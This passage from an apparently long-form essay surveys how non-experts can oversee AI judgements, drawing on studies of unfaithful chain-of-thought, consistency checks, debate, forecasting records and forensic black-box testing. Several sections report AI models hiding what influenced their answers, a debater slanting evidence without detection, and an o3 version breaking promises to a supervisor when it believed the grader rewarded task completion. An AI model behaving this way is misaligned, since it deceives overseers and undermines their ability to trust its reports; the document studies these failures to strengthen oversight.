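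Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, instead of looking inward. Better fabric is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the right is not.

Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection should be about, and so have encouraged too much scepticism. The shoppers may have accurately reported what they were thinking about as they chose. Such reports still wouldn't help an overseer much, because the stockings' position affected the choice and sincere answers to direct questions didn't reveal it.

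Something similar happens when Claude adds 36 and 59. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found two pathways working in parallel. One estimates the sum and the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but it had to find its own way to do it. Other models also use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix.

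Claude's account misdescribes what it did, but carrying the 1 is still a good way to check that the answer is 95. An account of the toxicity flag helps in this way only if the overseer can check the chemistry.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers measure how often a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer by introducing one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

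*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a larger version of this experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have been due to chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

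The results also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young used two methods, one of which used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
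|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but by the stricter test they acknowledged relying on the professor only about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. None of these percentages should therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model.

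An overseer may also see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge it at all. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

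A non-expert could instead give the reasoning to the same model in a separate session and ask whether it is sound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such a test on 69 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered. People had confirmed a blatantly illogical step in 13 of the answers. The model flagged all 13, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so only about a quarter of its flags were right. The paper takes the model's success on the 13, along with similar results, as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. However, a model that flags most answers will catch most of the real errors anyway.

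These experiments work because the researchers know what influenced the model, whereas nobody knows what led to the toxicity flag. But an overseer who suspects the AI is reacting to something irrelevant, such as the name of the compound's supplier, can test this without an explanation from the AI by changing the name and seeing whether the flag disappears.

### Looking for contradictions

Changing the supplier's name is a simple consistency check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The overseer picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the AI's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the overseer can't tell which.

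Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance that regulators will approve a drug by 2030 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that they won't. The two probabilities must sum to 100%, so at least one is off by ten percentage points or more. Somebody could make money by selling the forecaster two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if regulators approve the drug by 2030 and the other paying $1 if they don't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

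Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. In their imaginary market, prices move as people trade, which makes the profit smaller. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its not happening, then

inconsistency = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

This is zero when p and q sum to one. It is about 0.04 for the drug forecasts and 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The researchers start counting failures at 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but they score nearly 0.06 because the first implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, 11 times the chance given by the second.

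Other checks use more than two questions. If a forecaster gives the drug a 40% chance of passing its trial, and a 50% chance of approval if it passes, it should give a 20% chance of both. An answer of 30% would contradict its first two answers.

Even excellent systems fail some checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is not possible. The researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 positions (0.09%). In a position from a real game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but lowered that to 0% after Black made the move. A chess novice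 can see that something went wrong without knowing the right move.

The language models the researchers tested did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Both models are now very old, but these checks would work just as well on a new one.

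To run such a check, the overseer has to know which changes to the input shouldn't change the AI's answer. Chemists can write one molecule as several strings of symbols, and a screening AI should give the same answer for all of them. But it would be a mistake to use the mirror test from chess here, because a molecule and its mirror image can have different effects in the body.

### Whether consistent answers are accurate

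Consistency predicts accuracy to some extent in AI forecasters, which makes it more useful to check. Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency of several 2024 models with their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency on the conditional probability check, like the one about the drug trial, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions made from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Checking an event against its opposite was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, respectively.

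Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. A second way of measuring inconsistency gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers acknowledge that part of the relationship exists because better models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

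Consistency may also stop being a sign of accuracy once developers aim for it. The researchers built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless but consistent, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100% and rewording a question never changes its answer. A screening AI that called every compound safe would be just as consistent. An AI that learned from faulty records is more worrying if its errors agree with each other. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post on debate objected that people's wrong beliefs come in sets, with each belief protecting the others from contradiction, so comparing their arguments step by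 step won't settle much.

Conversely, an honest source can contradict itself a little. An election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard a model over such a small difference, so they measure how large a contradiction is as well as whether there is one. Fluri and colleagues asked models the same question four times to see how much of the inconsistency came from randomness. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large contradictions between answers to reworded questions.

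A large contradiction in the answers is good evidence that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Questioning a copy

Someone who knows where the questions are leading can often avoid a contradiction by being vague. Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a compound is "similar" to known liver toxins. If Bob shows that the molecules have different shapes, she can say she meant that they react in similar ways, or that she meant their shapes if he shows that they react differently.

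Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination. The organizers save a copy of Alice at the moment she makes the claim, and Bob can later ask the copy what "similar" meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has turned to, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Alice must either settle on a meaning in advance, which Bob can then attack, or risk her copies contradicting each other. You can't copy a person, so in debates between humans, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that claim answered instead.

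An overseer can use the same idea without a debate by asking an AI related questions in separate sessions. But agreement between the answers adds little evidence, because every copy of the AI learned from the same data. A copy can also answer "I don't know", which may be honest and doesn't contradict anything.

### True evidence that misleads

Asking whether each statement is true can miss a bias in which statements the AI chose to make. Suppose the overseer asks about compounds similar to the flagged one, and the AI correctly names three that damaged the liver but leaves out 20 that were harmless. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their debates, where every claim was correct and the honest side could challenge only one at a time. They added a question about which answer the claims supported as a whole, so that the debaters could argue about the overall impression.

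*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can slant its evidence without changing the verdict. In a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, Alice wins by proving that it is, but she selects evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, so nobody checks what she implies about it.

They prove this for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. Bob can object if one is too far off, but he is also estimating it, so the rules have to allow small differences. Alice can therefore move every probability slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to convey. If each shift is small enough, her chance of winning barely changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the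 number of steps, until she has conveyed nearly everything. With shifts half as big, she might need four times as many steps.

As a partial remedy, the researchers let Bob object to the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging exposes a persistent slant because honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out. A window of W steps can catch slants √W times smaller, so 100 steps can catch slants a tenth the size, though the judge has more to check. Under the bounds they prove, the window must be longer than 256 steps to guarantee catching the small slants that Alice could safely use under the old rules.

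The proof is about how much information gets through, and doesn't show that a judge would come to believe anything false. The remedy also applies only to a steady slant in a series of numbers, so it wouldn't reveal the 20 harmless compounds the AI left out.

### When answers count as evidence

If the overseer had a complete list of similar compounds, they could pick some at random instead of letting the AI choose. Zhang and colleagues base trust in a conversation with an AI on this kind of check. In their protocol, a person questions an AI about a fixed claim, and an answer counts as evidence only if it passes a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter what the AI says. Asking for clarification may help the person decide what to check next, but the AI's reply doesn't count as evidence.

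In their example, an AI has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel, and checks one at random against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1% chance of finding the problem, however eloquent the AI is.

The protocol also allows for human error. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it properly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

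r = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/r, and one failure ends the review. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts only once the evidence reaches 20. If the organizer checks properly 90% of the time, r is 0.991 for the schedule, and reaching that threshold takes about 330 passes, far more than the 20 checks that Zhang and colleagues allow in this example.

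Some claims need far fewer checks. A quick random test of whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five passes are enough if the person makes no mistakes. More checks aren't always better, though, because the person or the AI could make a mistake on any of them and cause a true claim to fail. If each check has a 98% chance of being free of mistakes, a true claim may have only a 67% chance of passing 20 of them. The overseer can follow up on suspicious answers as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check.

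The toxicity flag doesn't meet these conditions. A schedule with a conflict must break at least one requirement on the organizer's list, but if the AI flags a harmless compound, nobody can write a list of questions guaranteed to produce a wrong answer that the overseer would notice. The researchers also haven't tested the protocol on people, so nobody knows how large c is in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also studied looser conversations in which one model questions another and decides whether to accept its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without change, but only 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. They suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged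 only those it partly understood.

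## Judging a source by its past results

An overseer who can't check the toxicity flag or the AI's explanation of it may still be able to find out how often the AI's earlier flags were right. Goldman thought past results might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. The overseer can use them without knowing chemistry, given a list of what the AI claimed, how confident it was each time and what turned out to be true.

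### Scoring past forecasts

Suppose an AI made ten forecasts and eight came true. Whether that is a good record depends partly on how sure the AI was. The Brier score takes this into account by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If the AI gave each of the ten events an 80% chance, the eight that happened add 0.04 each and the two that didn't add 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, so the score is 0.16. If the AI gave each event a 95% chance, the eight hits add only 0.0025 each, but the two misses add 0.9025 each. The score is then 0.1825, which is worse because the extra confidence adds more to the total for the misses than it removes for the hits.

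Forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they actually believe. Somebody who believes that an event has probability q, but reports p, can expect a score of

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many simple rules are not proper. If the score were the unsquared gap between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 80% could expect 0.32 by saying 80% and a better score, 0.20, by saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

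A source is calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated source can still be useless. In the batch of 1,000 compounds, 100 were toxic, so somebody who knew only the base rate could give every compound a 10% chance and be perfectly calibrated without telling any two compounds apart. The screening AI can tell them apart to some extent, since 64% of the compounds it flags are toxic, compared with about 2.3% of the rest. Its score depends on the probabilities it attaches to its answers:

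| Forecaster | Chance given to the 125 flagged compounds | Chance given to the other 875 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who knows only the base rate | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Screening AI, overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Screening AI, calibrated | 64% | 2.3% | 0.048 |

The overconfident AI beats the calibrated forecaster who knows only the base rate. An overseer with a long enough record can also correct the overconfidence by treating each "certain" flag as a 64% chance. The overseer can't improve the base-rate forecaster's answers this way, because they contain no information about which compounds are toxic.

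Ten results are too few to judge a source this way. A source whose 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time will miss at least two out of ten about 9% of the time. The chance that it would miss at least 20 out of 100 is less than one in a million, so luck would be a very poor explanation for that record.

### Whether the source could have learned the skill

A short record can look good by luck, so it helps to know whether the source had any way to acquire the skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009) considered this question for human professionals in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied people with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

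Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) that skilled intuition requires two things. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict how well a share will do, its price would already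 reflect that information.

Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on an expert's confidence instead of past results. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt confident in them.

The first condition applies to an AI as much as to a person, because no source can learn to predict something that has no warning signs. However, an AI may be able to use signs too weak for people to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical methods, such as statistical formulas. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65. A formula is more likely than a clinician to pick up weak signs, and it applies them the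 same way every time. So an AI won't necessarily do badly at a task just because human experts do.

The second condition is harder to apply. An AI can practise on far more cases than a person could see in a lifetime, but the overseer also needs to know what kind of feedback it received. A model trained on chemists' opinions about toxicity has received feedback on what chemists think, and only indirect feedback on whether a compound damages the liver.

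Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he made the hunches come true. Something similar could happen if a laboratory discarded every compound an AI flagged as toxic and recorded it as toxic without testing it. The AI's flags would all appear correct, and a new AI trained on those records would learn the first AI's mistakes.

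Even a source that meets both conditions may lack skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they often missed important variables and paid too much attention to how a player looked. An overseer can use the conditions to judge where skill is possible, but needs past results to tell whether a particular source has it.

### AI systems with a measurable record

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. The answers to its questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, become known within months, so nobody has to follow a bot's reasoning to score it. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. The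 professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the success of the top ten bots is no reason to trust a bot picked at random.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says that a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but these results don't depend on his opinion.

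Predicting the results of experiments is closer to what the screening AI does. In BrainBench, a 2024 test, language models saw the abstract of a published neuroscience paper and a copy in which another model had changed the results. They picked the original more often than human experts did. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider this task easy because even a small model can get more than 80% right with some training. The model also sees the true result and only has to recognize it.

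Wen and colleagues built a system for a harder task. It reads descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which performed better across a set of benchmarks. The correct answers come from published experiments. To stop the model from remembering them, each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of pairs, about what guessing would give. After the researchers trained it on 6,000 older pairs and added a tool that looks up earlier papers, it was right on 77%.

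The model reached 77% accuracy after learning only which idea had won in each training pair. When the researchers instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%. They suspect this was because GPT-4.1 had written the sample reasoning itself, and much of it was unsound. Wen and colleagues describe the more accurate version as a black box that offers people little beyond a ranking of ideas, and they can't rule out that it relies on irrelevant features.

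They looked for such features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did little to mislead the system. They also used a language model to suggest shortcuts, such as favouring the more mathematical idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. Such features therefore seem to influence the system somewhat, but it doesn't seem to depend on them.

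The comparison with people is much smaller, covering 45 pairs about language models. Groups of five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 27.

A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that smaller, specially trained models match or beat frontier models at this kind of prediction, so the skill may not require an especially large model. The paper covers only language processing and doesn't show how much the predictions would help researchers choose what to work on.

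### When the only answer key is expert opinion

An experiment can show which of two methods scores higher on a benchmark, but there is often no comparable test of which research project is more worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for preferences they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

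The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain the difference, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores could mean that the models are poor judges of research, or that the researchers are. Suppose the researchers preferred the better proposal in 70% of the pairs. An AI that always recognized the better proposal would score 70%, and an AI that shared all the researchers' mistakes would score 100%. An overseer who judged AIs by this test could never discover that one had become a better judge than the researchers.

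Agreement among the experts doesn't solve this problem. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, although the majority did no better than guessing. Each expert's own vote counted towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with it 69% of the time. The agreement Baig and colleagues found is more impressive, because they compared researchers from separate discussion pairs. It is evidence that the researchers share a standard, but the standard could be a bad one. One reader of the *TASTE* post also objected that about ten minutes on each proposal was too little for a considered opinion.

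*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It scores more than 90,000 AI-written proposals by how closely they match what a research community later did, and the AIs fall well short. An overseer who hears that an AI has good or bad research judgement should ask who or what decided the right answers.

### How a good record can mislead

Even when forecasts are checked against real outcomes, a score means little unless the overseer knows how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster with a 100% hit rate on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts GPT-4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Someone who gives every compound a 1% chance of being toxic, in a batch where 1% are, would score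 about 0.01, far better than either, while knowing nothing about any particular compound. Scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

A source can sometimes score well because the questions come with most of the answer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price, which is already a good forecast. A forecaster with no skill would do well on these questions by copying that price.

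*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compared the forecasters with the market price itself. By 11 August, 442 of them had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because in 527 tests, about 26 forecasters could pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The typical superforecaster was one of the two entries that came closest, but didn't reliably beat the price either. AIs and superforecasters may have similar scores on these questions partly because both stay close to the market.

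Luck can also explain an impressive record if someone chose which records to show. If a company tries 100 versions of an AI on ten yes-or-no questions and all of them guess, about one version will get at least nine right. An overseer who hears only about that version would reasonably be impressed. Overseers can guard against this by having the source commit to its answers before anyone knows the outcomes, and by counting every answer from every version.

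A record also overrepresents claims that can be checked quickly. Wen and colleagues tested their system on unpublished ideas that had each taken other researchers an average of 103.4 hours to carry out. Liver damage from a drug can take years of use to appear, and until it does, an AI that called the drug safe will be recorded as correct. Kahneman and Klein think financial professionals and intelligence analysts become overconfident partly because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones, which they make with the same confidence.

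Short-term and long-term judgements may require different skills. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and they consider this typical. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill stops. It is also hard to tell where an AI's skill stops under distribution shift, when it moves to cases unlike those in its record.

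The system that Wen and colleagues tested may be less accurate on new ideas than on published ones. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs of published ideas, but on only 21 of 33 pairs made from unpublished ideas, or 63.6%. If its accuracy were still 77%, it would do that badly only about 6% of the time, while coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The 33 pairs matter more to anybody planning to use the system on new ideas, but there are too few of them to show whether its skill carried over.

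The source can change, as can the cases it judges. When Wen and colleagues gave the older GPT-3.5-turbo the same training, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so a system's record with one underlying model may not hold after the developer replaces that model. Kahneman and Klein also say that people should keep monitoring an algorithm in case conditions change, but that operators tend to become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. A good record may therefore lead people to stop collecting the results that would show it was out of date.

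### Sources that respond to being scored

An AI may also behave differently when it expects somebody to score its answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model can behave identically to one that simply does what they want.

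To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed about the grader. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the work.

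The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards. The size of this trend varied between tasks, and models that have had safety training may behave differently.

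Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model is reward-seeking, good scores on tests of its behaviour can't show how it will act when the grader is absent or mistaken. Track records have the same problem. An overseer uses results from scored cases to decide whether to trust the AI on unscored ones, and that inference fails if the AI behaves differently when it isn't scored. A longer record doesn't help, because it still contains only scored cases.

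How easily an AI can score well without being right depends partly on who or what decides the score. A bot can do well on a question about car deliveries only by forecasting them accurately. If people score the answers by their own judgement, an AI can also do well by telling them what they already believe. Even when laboratory tests decide the score, the screening AI might be more accurate on the compounds it expects to be tested. The overseer can make that harder by choosing compounds to test at random, after the AI has given all its answers. Random testing can't cover claims that nobody will ever be able to test, and the AI may be able to tell which claims those are.

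## Blind tests of skill that cannot be explained

A track record covers only the cases that happened to come up. An overseer can learn more by testing the source on cases where somebody else knows the answers, keeping those answers hidden from the source and counting its mistakes. Forensic scientists have the most experience with such tests, because fingerprint and firearms examiners give evidence that can send people to prison and nobody can check their judgement step by step. In a black-box study, researchers measure how often examiners are right and ignore how they decide.

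### How an examiner reaches a conclusion

A fingerprint examiner starts with a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene. If it is clear enough to use, the examiner compares it with a cleaner print from a known person and concludes that the same finger made both, that different fingers did, or that they can't tell. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* that examiners rely on their expertise, with no numerical standard for how much similarity is enough.

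Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. They first check features common to every gun of a model, such as its calibre. If those agree, they use a microscope to compare finer marks, which come from the manufacture and wear of a particular gun. Their professional association lets them declare a match when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which means the marks agree so closely that the examiner considers it a practical impossibility for another gun to have made them.

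*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the scientists and engineers on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), calls the definition circular. When PCAST asked the FBI Laboratory about the circularity, the laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

### Why experience can't replace a measured error rate

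PCAST accepted that experience might qualify a surgeon to judge whether another doctor had acted properly in an operation. But a match between two patterns means little unless someone has measured how often patterns from different sources look alike. Forensic examiners can't learn this from casework because they rarely find out which of their matches were wrong, so they lack the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

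A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. That rate assumes that the FBI knew of every mistake. The FBI also used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which its examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In nine of those cases, the hairs came from different people.

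The examiners' confidence isn't evidence of skill either, nor is agreement within their profession. PCAST points out that pseudosciences can also have professional societies, certificates and codes of ethics.

PCAST asks for two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (other examiners reach the same answer) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. An incompetent examiner can misuse a good method, so an overseer needs evidence of both.

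Researchers can establish the foundational validity of a simple DNA test by checking each step of the procedure. They can't do this when the procedure depends largely on the examiner's judgment, so PCAST requires black-box studies for such procedures.

### Inside a black-box study

Ulery and colleagues ran their test after the FBI matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombing to the wrong man. They used prints from known fingers, so they knew the correct answers. They made 520 pairs in which both prints came from the same finger and 224 in which they didn't. To make the second group difficult, they searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that closely resembled each latent print. Police searches also turn up such lookalikes, so examiners risk mistaking one for a match in real cases too.

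Software then showed each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs. The latent print appeared first, and the examiner saw the other print only after judging the latent one usable. The examiner then answered "same finger", "different fingers" or "inconclusive", and couldn't return to earlier pairs.

The researchers scored these answers against the truth. A false positive was a match between prints from different fingers, and a false negative was an exclusion of prints from the same finger. Inconclusive answers counted as neither. Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.15%. PCAST leaves out the 455 inconclusive answers because prosecutors usually rely on definite ones, and this raises the rate to 1 in 604.

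That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six errors. PCAST therefore wants jurors to hear the upper 95% confidence limit, which is 1 in 306. If the true rate were higher than that, a study of this size would produce six or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

False negatives were much more common, at 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of participants said they weren't aware of ever wrongly excluding a match since their training. More experienced examiners weren't significantly more accurate.

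A second study, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false positives in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 might be clerical errors, and without those the rate would be about 1 in 140. PCAST considers it wrong to drop errors after seeing the results, and a clerical error can also implicate the wrong person. PCAST concluded from the two studies that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity but produces far more false positives than most jurors would expect.

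### How much a perfect score proves

A source that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

p = 3 / n

If a source makes no errors in a series of independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 trials and 3% after 100. The rule is less accurate for small tests. For ten trials it gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%. By the exact formula, the liver model that classified all four non-toxic drugs correctly could still misclassify up to about 53% of such drugs.

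The trials have to be independent, but in practice they often aren't. In a firearms study by the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. When errors cluster like this, testing a few examiners many times reveals little about the profession, and few examiners have an error rate close to the average.

### Firearms studies

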